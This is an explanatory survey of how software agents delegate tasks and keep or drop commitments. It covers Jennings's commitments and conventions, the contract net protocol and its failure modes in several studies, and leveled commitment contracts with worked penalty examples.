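# How explicit contracts and implicit role expectations fail in multi-agent systems

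## Two ways agents come to rely on each other

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, called agents, that each choose their own actions towards a goal and exchange messages. Researchers first studied such systems as distributed artificial intelligence. In an early survey of that field, Castillo Hern described loosely coupled agents that must cooperate because one agent alone may lack the information to solve the whole problem or may not be the best suited to the work. Jennings (1993), in *Commitments and conventions*, added two more reasons to coordinate. One agent's decision can constrain another's, as the layout of rooms in a house constrains the plumbing. Agents may also share a limit, such as a budget, and exceed it together if each considers only its own part.

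A central controller could in principle direct all the agents, but Jennings argued that in a system of realistic size, the messages needed to keep it informed would swamp the network. He also argued that if the controller failed, all the other agents would be disabled. Most designers therefore distributed control, which leaves each agent with a partial view. Each agent must then act on beliefs about what the others will do, and it can form those beliefs in two ways.

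### One report, produced twice

Suppose a town council wants a short report on the cost of flooding. The council is the principal, the organisation the agents act for. Three agents work on the report: a searcher that finds documents, a writer that drafts, and a checker that compares the draft with the documents.

In one arrangement the writer takes the task from the council and splits it. It asks the searcher for every official damage estimate since 2015, with page numbers, by ten o'clock, and the searcher replies that it accepts. It asks the checker to compare each figure in the draft with its source and to return a list of mismatches within an hour of receiving the draft, and the checker accepts too. The writer is now a manager, the agent that hands out a subtask, and the other two are contractors, the agents that accept one. (The contract net, a protocol from the early 1980s in which agents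 bid for tasks that a manager advertises, is one way of reaching such agreements.)

In the other arrangement, the designer gives each agent a one-line description of its role, such as searcher, writer or checker, and a folder they all share. The agents don't ask each other for anything. The searcher puts the sources it finds in the folder, the writer starts when the folder looks full enough, and the checker checks whatever draft appears.

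When nothing goes wrong, the council receives the same report under the agreement as under the role descriptions. Jennings makes the general point with the philosopher John Searle's example of people in a park who all run to the only tree when it starts to rain. They move exactly as dancers would if their choreography brought them to that tree, but only the dancers are coordinating. The two arrangements differ in what the writer can conclude when something is missing. If the folder is empty at ten past ten, the agreement tells the writer that the searcher is late, whereas under the role descriptions the searcher may still be looking, may have found nothing, may have crashed, or may be waiting to be told which documents to find.

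### What makes a contract, and what makes an expectation

An explicit contract is a stated agreement in which one agent accepts a described subtask from another. A role expectation is an assumption that an agent will do what its role calls for without agreeing to each task separately.

Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), took the underlying relation apart. They treat a task x as a pair (α, g), where α is an action and g the state of the world that results from it. Agent A "weakly delegates" x to agent B when six conditions hold:

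- A has the achievement of x as a goal.
- A believes that B has the power to achieve x.
- A believes that B will achieve x in time and, if B is the kind of agent that has intentions, that B intends to.
- A prefers to achieve x through B.
- A makes it a goal that x comes about through B.
- Given that goal, A aims not to do x itself.

All six conditions concern A. Castelfranchi writes in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents* that the agent doing the work can be unaware that anyone is counting on it. The last condition creates most of the risk because A has left x to B, so x may not get done if A's belief about B is wrong.

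"Strict delegation", which Falcone and Castelfranchi also call a contract, adds a request or order from A and acceptance by B. Afterwards A and B mutually believe that A wants x, that A is leaving it to B, that B has a social commitment to A to achieve x, and that B intends to do so. Mutual belief means that each agent believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. Jennings points to a 1984 proof by Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses that agents cannot reach this state when messages may get lost or delivery times are uncertain. Taken literally, the definition rules out contracts on any ordinary network.

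Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, avoids the difficulty by defining a social commitment as a relation in which a debtor owes it to a creditor to bring something about. The commitment can exist whatever either agent believes or intends. This definition is more practical for a contract because anyone with the record of messages can tell whether the searcher accepted. But it doesn't help predict whether the searcher will deliver, and for that the searcher's beliefs and intentions still matter.

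A role expectation is weak delegation in which A's belief about B rests on B's role. This belief can be more than a guess. Singh observes that an organisation may expect a paramedic nurse to follow a standard procedure for apparent heart failure and a cardiologist to weigh further risks first. Cavedon and Sonenberg (1998), in *On social commitment, roles and preferred goals*, likewise model obligations that arise from an agent's roles in particular relationships. So B may well have a duty, but it has not accepted this subtask, in this wording, from A.

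### Why real systems contain both

No contract states everything it depends on. *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor* argues that a manager who wants to use a contractor's local knowledge cannot specify the task fully, and that a helpful contractor must often go beyond the literal request. The writer requests damage estimates without mentioning duplicates, explaining what to do if the archive is offline, or forbidding invented page numbers. It expects the searcher to handle these matters because of what a searcher is for, so the contract depends on a role expectation.

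Jennings found a similar gap in even the simplest request. An agent that requests a resource from another also needs to know when it is ready. Unless the request comes with a rule about reporting, the agent producing the resource can do exactly what it agreed to do and still leave the other waiting. Singh argues that the commitment itself can depend on convention, since a price quote commits a merchant to sell at that price only because people in that trade understand quotes that way.

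Roles can be explicit too. A designer can write them down, and an agent can accept one, without any agent accepting a particular subtask. In Jennings's example, a set of agents diagnoses faults in an electricity network. One takes the role of diagnosing high-voltage faults, and the others plan their own work assuming that it is dealing with all of them. Even in the contract net, an agent that takes on the role of "manager" or "contractor" is expected to behave accordingly before any contract exists.

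### Commitments and conventions

Two terms from Jennings's paper describe both arrangements. A commitment is an agent's pledge to carry out a course of action, which makes the agent predictable. A convention is a rule for monitoring a commitment, dropping it, and telling other agents that it has been dropped, which lets agents respond when the world changes.

A commitment also ties up resources. A searcher that has promised the writer its time until ten should not promise that time to another agent. Jennings asks that an agent's commitments be consistent with each other and with its beliefs, as far as the agent can tell. Because those beliefs are incomplete, an agent can commit in good faith to something impossible.

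A convention lists reasons for reconsidering a commitment and the actions to take in response. In Jennings's sample convention for agents with limited communication, an agent drops a commitment when it has satisfied it, when the commitment has become unattainable, or when the motivation for it has gone. If the agent succeeded, it informs every agent with a related commitment. If it gave up, it always informs agents whose work strongly depends on the result, meaning that they cannot succeed without it. It informs those with a weak dependency, for whom the result would merely have been useful, only when the communication channels have room. For example, if the archive goes offline at half past nine, the searcher drops its commitment and tells the writer. A second agent that hoped to reuse the documents for a different report, but could manage without them, may not be told.

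Jennings reports experiments by David Kinny and Michael Georgeff on how readily agents should reconsider their plans. "Bold" agents, which never reconsidered, did better than "normal" ones at every rate of change tested, and normal agents did better than "cautious" ones. Jennings adds that a relatively sophisticated convention becomes much more valuable where conditions are uncertain and change fast, so the result doesn't justify doing without one.

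For a group that commits itself jointly to a goal, Jennings sets a minimum. Each member must tell the others when its commitment to the goal or to the team changes, and must reconsider its own position when another member's commitment changes. This duty is, on his account, the only thing that separates a team from a set of agents whose individual commitments happen to interlock. In a later chapter, Jennings, in *Coordination Techniques for Distributed Artificial Intelligence*, gives rules about informing others their own name, "social conventions", and writes coordination as a sum:

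Coordination = Commitments + Conventions + Social Conventions + Local Reasoning

The 1993 paper goes beyond these definitions. Jennings's main claim is that every coordination mechanism ultimately reduces to commitments and their conventions. He defends it by taking three techniques that mention neither and restating them in those terms.

The technique closest to role expectations is organisational structure, which assigns roles and lines of authority. Jennings treats taking a role as a high-level, long-lasting commitment to a type of activity, and periodic review of the structure as its convention. In a second technique, agents tell each other which part of the problem they are working on. Such an announcement is a medium-term commitment, because an agent that then works on a different part misleads the others. In Edmund Durfee's system of this type, agents told each other only about significant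 changes of plan, which Jennings counts as an implicit convention. The third technique is multi-agent planning, where agents fix their actions and interactions in advance. Here the commitments are detailed and short-lived, and the convention determines when the agents plan again.

This argument works by redescription, and it is hard to see what could refute it. Jennings allows both lists in a convention to be empty, so an agent that never reconsiders anything and never tells anyone anything still fits the scheme. The scheme works better as a checklist than as a theory. A designer can use it to check what each agent in an existing system has pledged and what rule covers a change of mind. Jennings remarks that explicit conventions had received less attention in the three techniques.

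The translation into commitments is least convincing for roles. The agent in the electricity network has committed itself to a type of work, while its colleagues rely on it to handle each particular fault. If the agents decide separately whether a particular fault belongs to that type, they may disagree, and calling the role a commitment does not settle which of them is right.

### Four questions for comparing the arrangements

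Under the contracts, the searcher owes estimates to the writer. The council benefits from them but is not the creditor, just as a shipper in Singh's example owes delivery to the merchant and not to the customer who gets the parcel. Commitments can also be conditional. The checker owes its list only once a draft arrives, and failing to return the list after that is a violation. The creditor is harder to identify under the role descriptions. Singh suggests that a member can owe its duties to the team itself, even without knowing who else belongs to it, but then some agent has to act for the team when a member falls short.

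A deadline helps agents notice work that never arrives, but not work that arrives with mistakes. Falcone and Castelfranchi list four possibilities for checking a delegated task: the manager checks it, the contractor checks its own work, a third agent checks it, or nobody does. They note that the choice may be implicit in the agents' roles, in which case two agents can each assume that the other is checking.

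The convention, if there is one, determines what happens next. The writer might look for another searcher, extend the deadline, or tell the council that the report will be late. A role description alone doesn't specify what to do. Jennings criticised Eric Werner's earlier theory of roles for this omission. The theory had no mechanism for reassessing a commitment, so an agent that adopted a role had to keep to it indefinitely.

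Every part of the flood report is necessary, so one missing part spoils the whole. Alternatives reduce this danger, though less than one might expect. If two agents can do the same search, one may stand down because the other has taken the job. If the active searcher then fails, the idle one must step in, but by then it may have made other commitments. Jennings describes how it may have to delay or abandon these, which affects agents that had no part in the original task.

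### Three kinds of failure

An agent may be unable to do a task, may choose not to do it, or may do something other than what was wanted. These failures need different remedies, and a system that handles one well can miss another entirely.

Inability means that an agent cannot do its task, as when a searcher's archive is offline. It corresponds to Jennings's "unattainable", and a convention handles it well if the agent knows about the problem and is still running. A searcher that has crashed cannot follow a convention, so the writer can learn of the failure only from the lack of a reply.

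A searcher fails by choice when it could finish but no longer has a reason to, for example because a more valuable job has come in. Jennings's sample convention lists this separately, as loss of motivation, but handles it like inability, with the agent dropping the commitment and telling those who depend on it. The difference matters to the writer because a better offer might bring back a searcher that has lost interest but can't bring back the archive.

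The remaining kind often starts from good intentions. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish several ways a contractor can depart from a request in order to help. It can do more than the manager asked, reach the same result by a different plan, or do both. In "hyper-critical help", it serves an interest the manager had not considered, without carrying out the requested action or fully achieving the requested result. Falcone and Castelfranchi think managers usually welcome such initiative. It causes trouble when the change interferes with other agents' parts of the plan, when the manager disagrees about what the new action will achieve, or when the contractor has exceeded its role. Misreading the request can lead to the same mismatch without any helpful intention.

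Here, following the reporting rules misleads the group. A searcher that returns newspaper estimates instead of official ones believes it has satisfied its commitment, so under Jennings's sample convention it announces success to every agent with related work. The writer drafts from the newspaper figures. The checker then compares the draft with the documents, as it agreed to do, and finds no mismatches.

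## How the contract net hands out a subtask, and where each step can fail

The writer of the flood report knew which searcher to ask, but in a network of dozens of programs, an agent with work to hand out often doesn't know who could take it. In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) called this the connection problem and proposed to solve it by negotiation, in which managers advertise tasks and idle agents bid for them. The agents are "nodes", computers that share no memory but can all message each other. A node is a manager or a contractor only for a particular contract, so it can manage one task while being a contractor for another.

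Smith tried the protocol in a simulator called CNET. His main example is a network that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Some nodes have sensors but little computing power. Others can process signals but have no sensors, so when the network starts up they act as managers and must find sensor nodes to supply them with data. The two kinds of node use different criteria to choose a match. A manager looks for contractors that are spread well over its area and have a mix of sensor types. A sensor node looks for the nearest manager, because distance makes communication problems more likely.

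### The announcement, and what silence means

Node 25, a processing node, broadcasts an announcement for contract 22-3-1. The message has four slots:

- The task abstraction describes the job briefly. It gives the type, "signal", and the manager's position, 47° north and 17° east.
- The eligibility specification states what a bidder must have, here a sensor and a position in area A.
- The bid specification states what a bid must contain, here the bidder's position and the name and type of each of its sensors.
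- The expiration time is the deadline for bids, here 17:30 on 28 February 1979.

Each qualifying sensor node ranks the announcements it hears by distance and bids to the nearest manager just before that manager's deadline. Smith thinks a late bid does little harm, because at worst the manager chooses from a poorer set of bids.

Getting no bids is more serious. All the nodes may be busy, or an idle, eligible node may rank the task too low to bid on it. It may also be that no node could take the task even if idle, because the manager's eligibility rule is too strict or because no node has the necessary data. Repeating the announcement can help if nodes are busy or rank other tasks higher, but not if the manager's own rule excludes every node. In the basic protocol, the manager can't distinguish these cases, because a node that doesn't bid sends nothing. CNET announces the task again by default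 when there are no bids, so a manager that required a sensor type no node had would keep announcing the task indefinitely.

When a manager repeatedly gets no bids, Smith lets it request an "immediate response bid", which asks nodes to reply at once instead of waiting until they are free. A node that doesn't make an ordinary bid then answers that it is busy, that it is ineligible, or that it ranked the task low. If every node is busy, the manager waits and tries again. If every node is ineligible, it can loosen the eligibility rule. If they all ranked the task low, it can wait in the hope that they will soon finish the work they preferred. In any of these cases, it can also do the task itself when it has time.

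Replies to the special request explain much of the silence, but a crashed node doesn't send one. The reply "ineligible" doesn't identify which condition failed, so the manager has to guess which one to relax. A looser rule may admit a contractor that shouldn't have the job, such as a sensor outside area A that sends good signals about the wrong roads.

When nearly every node is busy, Smith's protocol also lets the negotiation run in reverse. An idle node broadcasts that it is available and describes the tasks it wants, and a manager with a suitable task awards it to that node directly. This cuts down on task announcements that no node is free to answer.

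### Bids that bind, and awards that come too late

Node 42 bids with its position and its three sensors, S1 and S2 of one type and T1 of another. Node 25 ranks bids as they arrive. It can award the contract as soon as it receives a satisfactory bid, or wait for the deadline and take the best. In the example, it awards node 42 the contract and requires it to use S1 and S2.

Bids are binding in this protocol, and a node can have several outstanding at once, so it may win several contracts at about the same time. It works through them in the order they arrived. CNET doesn't interrupt a running task, so an urgent contract can wait behind a trivial one. The urgent task's manager already has a contractor and no reason to look for another, even though work on the task hasn't started.

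Smith considered three ways of preventing this and rejected them all. He rejected letting nodes refuse awards because every award would then need at least one more message. If a node could have only one bid outstanding, a losing bidder would sit idle until the announcement expired. Telling losers promptly would shorten that wait, but he expected it to increase traffic by a very large amount. He called his choices tentative and asked for further analysis.

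Some later designs put a time limit on a bid, which can lead to a failure that Dellarocas and Klein (2000) describe in *An Experimental Evaluation of Domain-Independent Fault Handling Services in Open Multi-Agent Systems*. The manager takes too long to decide, the bid expires, and the bidder accepts other work and turns down the award when it comes. The manager finds this out soonest if the bidder sends a refusal. Otherwise, it could ask the bidder directly or wait for a result that never arrives.

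Smith's 1980 protocol includes a refusal message only for "directed contracts". When a manager has already identified a suitable node, it can skip the announcement and send that node an award. Because the node hasn't bid, it hasn't yet accepted the task, so it must reply with an acceptance or with a refusal that gives a reason, such as lacking the procedures for that type of task. If it refuses, the manager by default announces the task to all nodes. In ordinary negotiation, the bid counts as acceptance in advance, and the winning node never confirms that its bid still holds.

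A bidder also has to decide when to reserve resources for work it may not get. If it reserves them when it bids, it may lose the contract after keeping them from other tasks. If it waits, it may win more work than it can do. Schillo, Fischer and Kray (2001), in *The eager bidder problem*, treat this as a basic difficulty for agents that take part in many contract nets at once. They compare several strategies and conclude that none is best in every setting.

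### A job that nobody took

CNET's nodes could end up with too many contracts. In *Debugging Agent Interactions*, Flater reports the opposite failure in a simulated workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A manager called the Guardian had three jobs to place with three workcells, named Good, Cheap and Fast. Good took two time slices per job and charged 1,000 units of currency, Cheap took two and charged 500, and Fast took one and charged 1,000. The Guardian asked for bids on all three jobs at once and chose the cheapest bid for each. Flater expected each workcell to get one job, but usually Cheap got one, Fast got one, and the third job went to nobody.

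The order of events explains why. The call for Job 1 arrived first, and all three workcells bid and tentatively scheduled it. When the call for Job 2 came, Good and Cheap refused because it conflicted with Job 1, while Fast had room for both and bid. All three then refused Job 3. The Guardian gave Job 1 to Cheap and Job 2 to Fast only after those refusals. This left Fast with time to spare and Good with nothing to do, so Good's refusal of Job 3, though correct when sent, was out of date moments later.

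Flater could work out this sequence only after changing the software to attach reasons to refusals. The message display had shown seven refusals, two of them sent by workcells in reply to being rejected. None gave a usable reason, although the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body for agent software, had specified that refusals should include one.

To test possible repairs, he wrote a formal model of the negotiation and had a program list every order in which the jobs could be handed out. A model with all three workcells grew too large to analyse, so he dropped Good. Cheap had time for one job and Fast for two, just enough to cover all three jobs. Of the 66 possible sequences, 36 left a job unassigned. The proportion would be higher in practice, because calls sent together usually arrive before the Guardian has settled any of them.

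Several obvious repairs turned out to be limited:

- Workcells could hold back their answers while their schedules were tentatively full. This can produce a deadlock, in which Cheap waits for a decision on Job 1 while the Guardian waits for Fast to answer about it, and Fast waits for decisions on Jobs 2 and 3 while the Guardian waits for Cheap.
- The Guardian could negotiate one job at a time. That works when there is only one manager, but it makes later jobs wait.
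- The Guardian could ask again after a failure. All three jobs then got done, but only because Fast could start one slice late and still finish on time.

The solution that worked was "two-stage commitment", in which a bid no longer binds the workcell or reserves any of its time. When the Guardian accepts a bid, the workcell either agrees, which makes the contract firm, or backs out, in which case the Guardian turns to another bidder. For example, if Cheap and Fast both bid on all three jobs, Cheap would agree to one and back out of the other two, and Fast would take those. In all 72 possible sequences of the revised model, workcells took all three jobs.

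The fix works because a workcell commits only after it knows which job it has won. In Smith's terms, it extends the refusal message from directed contracts to every award, an option Smith had considered and rejected to save messages. The drawback is that the manager's acceptance no longer settles who will do the job. Flater's model assumes that messages take no time and that every workcell answers, so it doesn't show how long a manager should wait for an agreement from a workcell that has crashed. He cautions that two-stage commitment might not suit every coordination problem.

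### False bids and poached resources

A bid is the bidder's own description of itself. In the sensing network, the manager has no reason to doubt it, because the nodes all cooperate on one problem. Dellarocas and Klein considered systems whose agents come from independent developers, who may have made mistakes or may intend fraud. Managers in such a system might find bidders through a matchmaker, a directory of agents and the skills they claim. An agent that claimed every skill and promised to finish any task almost instantly could win many or even all of the system's tasks, then return wrong results or none.

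A deadline for results gives weak protection against false bids, and none if the bidder returns wrong results on time. If the bidder returns nothing, the manager announces the task again, and the same agent can make the same attractive bid. Dellarocas and Klein propose keeping a record of which agents deliver what they promised and excluding those that consistently don't. The record is useful only if an excluded agent can't return under a new name, and their design includes an authority that certifies identities. They did not test this defence, because their experiments dealt only with agents that die.

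Urgent tasks can also go undone when every agent is honest and functioning. Suppose a batch of long, unimportant tasks is announced while the nodes are idle. The nodes bid on them, as they should, and are all busy when an urgent task arrives. Dellarocas and Klein, following Chia, Neiman and Lesser's *Poaching and distraction in asynchronous agent activities* (1998), call this "resource poaching". In the 1980 protocol, the urgent task's manager could use immediate response bids to learn that all the nodes were busy, but would still have to wait.

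Smith thought it would be useful to let urgent work interrupt other work, but he found it hard to say what should count as sufficient reason for an interruption. Dellarocas and Klein describe a remedy in which a monitoring service compares the average priority of waiting tasks with that of tasks in progress. If the waiting tasks have a higher average priority, the service tells contractors to set their current work aside and bid on them. The service needs information about the whole system, which an individual manager doesn't have, and it delays managers whose contractors had done nothing wrong.

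Chia and colleagues argue that agents that don't model what others may do next can schedule badly, even with perfect, instantaneous knowledge of each other's resource requirements. In their system for scheduling airport resources, coordination mechanisms that prevented poaching and a related behaviour, distraction, improved the schedules significantly.

### Reports, termination and the claim of reliability

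Once node 42 has its contract, it communicates with its manager mainly through reports. A final report delivers the completed result. An interim report delivers part of it, and the manager can have the contractor stop after each part until told to continue. By default, CNET adds whatever a report contains to the manager's stored results. A designer can supply a procedure to check the reported results, but the protocol doesn't require one.

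The manager can also end a contract early with a termination message. The contractor then stops work on the task and on any outstanding subcontracts. The contractor has no matching message for withdrawing, and later researchers added rules and penalties for that case.

Smith claimed that no single node's failure can completely block negotiation, because any node can announce tasks or bid on them. Smith also claimed that because each manager has an explicit link to its contractors, it can detect that one has failed, announce the task again, and award it to another node.

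The claim about recovery assumes that the manager is still running and can tell a failed contractor from a slow one. The protocol does little to help it make that distinction. The expiration time in the announcement applies to bids, and no message has a slot for the date when the work is due. A manager could write a due date into the task specification, but it would have to allow for other contracts that may be ahead in the contractor's queue. Smith mentions that a lower layer of the network can exchange routine status checks, but these show only that a node is running, not that it is making progress on contract 22-3-1.

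Recovery also assumes that the failed contractor returned no result, rather than a wrong one, and that another suitable node is available in time. Even then, the new award may leave behind subtasks that the failed contractor had handed on, and the delay may cause deadlines higher in the task tree to expire.

If the manager fails, its contractors may keep working with no manager to receive their results. Smith had nodes keep records of recently completed contracts to make recovery easier, but he didn't specify which node would take over as manager and ask for those records.

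### What happened when agents were destroyed

Noack, Marsh and Shekh (2015), in *Negotiation Protocol Comparison for Task Allocation in Highly Dynamic Environments*, tested what happens to a task when either party is lost. They worked at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group and used a simulation in which a team of agents had to destroy stationary targets, each target being one task. They compared five protocols:

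- The contract net followed Smith's paper.
- The extended contract net had two rounds of bidding and allocation, with temporary bids that agents could revise.
- In the distributed contract net, agents sent their bids to each other instead of to a manager. Each then worked out the same ranking, which determined who took the task.
- The "simple" protocol let busy agents bid and dropped the contractor's report.
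- The "hybrid" protocol began as the contract net and switched to the distributed version if an agent got no response.

Noack and colleagues varied the number of agents and the number of targets from 10 to 100 each, and ran every variation 1,000 times for up to 1,000 time steps. In one test, no agents were lost. In another, the manager could be destroyed just after announcing a task, with a probability varied from 0 to 100 per cent. In the last, the contractor could be destroyed after receiving its task. The table gives results for equal numbers of agents and tasks. Its figures for lost managers come from runs in which the manager was certain to be destroyed, and its completion rates are averages over all team sizes.

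| Protocol | Tasks completed, no losses | Tasks completed, managers lost | Messages with 100 agents, no losses | Messages with 100 agents, managers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract net | 99.97% | 0% | 19,592 | 9,716 |
| Extended | 99.98% | 0% | 40,158 | 10,006 |
| Distributed | 99.97% | 90.7% | 997,790 | 326,578 |
| Simple | 99.92% | 0% | 20,100 | 10,006 |
| Hybrid | 99.97% | 87.3% | 30,108 | 312,022 |

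When no agents were lost, the choice of protocol made almost no difference to how much work got done, but the distributed version used about 50 times as many messages as the contract net in a team of 100. The hybrid avoided most of that extra traffic until agents began to disappear. Noack and colleagues think the delay in switching probably explains why it then completed slightly less work than the distributed version.

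The zeros are expected under these conditions. If every manager fails right after announcing its task, no manager is left to receive the bids, so a protocol that depends on the manager has to score zero. This is consistent with Smith's claim that one failure can't block all negotiation, because other nodes could still announce other tasks. But if only the manager is tracking a task, the task is lost when the manager fails.

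The loss of contractors tested Smith's claim about recovery more directly. Under all five protocols, if an agent was destroyed after receiving a task, that task was never completed. Noack and colleagues had implemented each published protocol from the details in its original paper. Smith had written that a manager could detect a failed contractor and announce the task again, but the protocol only made this possible, and none of its messages carried it out. A final report doesn't help if the manager has no rule for what to do when it fails to arrive. The simple protocol, which had no such report, did no worse in this test than the others.

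Noack and colleagues suggest a timeout, after which the manager announces the task again, but warn that this could add unnecessary delay. If the timeout is too short, a second agent could start on a task that the first was about to finish. They also suggest "sentinels", separate agents that watch for failures and announce lost tasks again, though sentinels can fail too and would need replacements.

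The experiment was favourable to the protocols in other respects. All agents had the same abilities, were honest, never ran out of resources and could always communicate. Any one of them could finish a task alone. The experiment therefore did not test the effects of false bids, overly strict eligibility rules or tasks that depend on each other.

### Why dependence between subtasks weakens the protocol

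Smith thought the contract net best suited problems that break down into a hierarchy of relatively independent subtasks and need little global information or synchronisation. His examples were heuristic search, in which nodes can explore different possibilities separately, and the interpretation of audio or video signals. The sensing network fits well because node 42 can extract features from its own signals without waiting for a neighbour. If node 42 fails, the manager loses one part of the map and can look for another sensor nearby.

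The protocol can handle subtasks that must follow a fixed order. The manager keeps a list of what each subtask depends on and announces a subtask only when those dependencies are complete. In the flood report, it wouldn't look for a checker until the draft existed. If the writing contractor fails, checking waits until the manager has noticed the failure, held another round of bidding and received a new draft. An agent that was free to check when the project began may have taken other work by then. By default, the manager accepts reports without inspecting them, so it would announce the checking subtask on schedule even if the draft contained a mistake.

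Some subtasks have no fixed order but still have to fit together, like the rooms and the plumbing in Jennings's house. Smith gave each contract record a slot for "related contractors", so that nodes working on connected subtasks could contact each other without going through the manager. But the slot doesn't oblige the contractor moving a wall to tell the one laying the pipes.

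## What a contract leaves out, and how agents withdraw from one

In Smith's contract net, a bid bound the contractor, but the manager could cancel the contract even after the contractor had done part of the work. In *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, Sandholm and Lesser (2001) note that this worked because the agents were cooperative, so a contractor accepted losing some of its effort without compensation. Agents that work for different principals don't accept that loss, so designers of negotiation systems for self-interested agents had usually made contracts binding on both sides, an arrangement called full commitment.

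Under full commitment, an agent must carry out a contract that looked profitable at the start even if it becomes a burden because a resource has broken down, a better offer has arrived, or the agent has finished a calculation it had only approximated before bidding. Before each bid, the agent must also check that it could do all its work if every outstanding bid succeeded. Sandholm and Lesser report that these checks often take up much of an agent's computing effort. An agent that plans to subcontract parts of a task must first have firm offers from contractors or be able to do the work profitably itself.

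One remedy is to write the possible changes into the contract. The searcher in the flood report might agree to deliver by ten o'clock, or by noon if the archive is offline. Such "contingency contracts" soon become unwieldy, because events can matter in combination, and ten events that may or may not happen give 1,024 possible cases. The principal may not know all the relevant events, or may find them too laborious to program into the agent. And if only the searcher can see whether the archive is offline, it has a reason to report a false outage to get two more hours.

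### A price for leaving

Sandholm and Lesser's alternative is the leveled commitment contract, which states the work, the price, and a penalty for each side. Either agent can withdraw at any time by paying its penalty to the other, without negotiating or proving that anything has changed. The size of the penalty sets the level of commitment, from none at zero to full when the penalty is high enough. These penalties are meant to let an agent leave when it has something better to do, whereas ordinary penalty clauses are meant to make people keep their contracts.

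The simplest decision rule compares what the agent would get by leaving with what it would get by staying. Let r be the contract price, y what a rival job would pay the contractor, and b the contractor's penalty. The contractor withdraws if

y − b > r

The manager follows a corresponding rule. If someone else would do the work for x and the manager's penalty for withdrawing is a, the manager withdraws if x + a < r.

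This freedom to leave can make a deal possible where full commitment would not. In one of Sandholm and Lesser's examples, the manager expects a later offer to do the work at a price between 0 and 100, and the contractor expects a later job paying between 0 and 110, with all values in each range equally likely. The manager therefore won't pay more than 50 under a binding contract, and the contractor won't take less than 55, so no binding price suits both. If they instead agree on a price of 52.5 and either can withdraw by paying a penalty, 30 for the manager and 20 for the contractor, the manager's expected cost falls to about 45.8 and the contractor's expected income rises to about 61.7. Both gain because the manager can still take a very cheap offer and the contractor a very well-paid job.

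### Waiting for the other side to leave

The simple rule ignores what the other agent might do. If the manager withdraws first, the contractor can take its rival job without paying a penalty, and it collects the manager's penalty too. A contractor that thinks this is likely may stay in a contract it would rather leave.

Suppose the contractor has to announce its decision first, and let q be the probability that the manager will withdraw if the contractor stays. Staying is then worth y + a with probability q and r otherwise, so the contractor withdraws only if

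y − b > q(y + a) + (1 − q)r

In the example, the manager withdraws if its new offer is below 22.5, so q is 0.225. Under the simple rule, the contractor would leave for any job paying more than 72.5. Once it allows for the manager's possible withdrawal, it leaves only for a job paying more than about 87. With an offer of 80, it would get 60 by leaving but about 65 on average by staying.

When both agents must decide whether to withdraw without knowing the other's choice, each can stay in the contract hoping the other will withdraw. They may then keep a contract that both would be better off without. Sandholm and Lesser prove that leveled commitment can still improve on full commitment, but they concede that the result can fall far short of the best possible one.

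The order in which agents announce their decisions also matters. Without a trusted third party, each agent wants to announce last, because if it learns that the other has withdrawn, it can claim that it meant to stay and so collect the penalty. Sandholm and Lesser suggest that the agents exchange encrypted decisions and release the keys only after both decisions have arrived. They also see advantages in having the agents decide in sequence, since the second can then use the simple rule if the first has stayed, and has no reason to withdraw if the first has left.

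### When withdrawal does more harm than good

For example, a contractor might expect a profit of 4 from its contract and be able to leave for a penalty of 3. It is then offered another job with a profit of 9, but it cannot do both. Switching would earn it 9 − 3 = 6, which is more than 4, so it withdraws. Its manager loses 8 from the missing work, before counting the penalty it receives. In the table, the manager's position under the original contract is zero.

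| Outcome | Contractor | Manager | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract kept | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Withdrawal with a penalty of 3 | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| Withdrawal with a penalty of 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the contractor leaves, the joint result falls from 4 to 1 whatever the penalty, because the penalty only moves money from one agent to the other. But the penalty can change whether the contractor leaves. With a penalty of 8, the contractor would get only 1 by leaving, so it would stay. Any penalty above 5 would have been enough, but 8 has the advantage of matching the manager's loss. If the rival job had paid 13, the contractor would still have left, the manager would have been fully compensated, and their joint result would have been 5 instead of 4.

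To set the penalty at 8, the agents must know the loss in advance, and the manager has a reason to exaggerate it. Sandholm and Lesser recommend that agents agree on penalties for each contract instead of having the market's designer fix them for everyone, but agents can make mistakes when they do this. In another of their examples, a contractor gives up work worth 55 to accept a contract at 60, which the manager can leave for a penalty of 10. The contractor believes the manager will never find a replacement cheap enough to make leaving worthwhile. There is actually a 50% chance that the manager will, and by then the contractor's other work is gone, so the contractor gets 35 on average instead of the 60 it expected.

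One agent's withdrawal can also cause another higher up the chain. Suppose the injured manager is the writer of the flood report. Its contract with the council was worth 10 to the writer, but is worth only 2 without the searcher's documents. Another client offers the writer a job worth 6, and leaving the council carries a penalty of 3, so switching would be worth 3. While the searcher was at work, the writer had no reason to leave, because 3 is less than 10. Now 3 is more than 2, so the writer withdraws too. The searcher's penalty payment doesn't affect this decision, because the writer keeps it either way. The council loses its report, and the searcher didn't take that loss into account when it decided to withdraw.

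Leveled commitment makes such chains easier to start. Sandholm and Lesser count it as an advantage that an agent can accept a set of tasks before finding contractors for them, knowing it can withdraw if it finds none. But the agent that assigned the tasks may already have made plans based on that acceptance.

Agents may also withdraw and sign up again in an endless loop. A rule that an offer lapses once either side has withdrawn doesn't prevent this, because the agents can make a new contract with the same content. Sandholm and Lesser propose penalties that rise over time, so that agents can withdraw for a small penalty at first but later have to settle. The penalties can't reset with each new contract, because short-sighted agents could then keep looping at the low early rates.

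Fixing penalties in advance may not be best in every system. In 2001, Excelente-Toledo, Bourne and Jennings tested self-interested agents with different degrees of commitment and different penalties. Penalties set according to the circumstances when an agent withdrew worked better than fixed ones, and agents with an intermediate degree of commitment did better than those with total or loose commitment.

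### Withdrawal among agents that want to help

Agents that share a goal don't need a penalty to make them consider each other's losses, but they still have to know what those losses are. Van Dyne (2003), in *Negotiated Decommitment in a Collaborative Agent Environment*, tested whether it helps to ask about them. Each agent in the simulation controlled a radar sensor with three sectors, only one of which could be active at a time. To locate a moving target well, the tracking software needed measurements from three sensors within two seconds. An agent that detected a target therefore asked its neighbours to watch for the target along its predicted path, and they committed time in their schedules.

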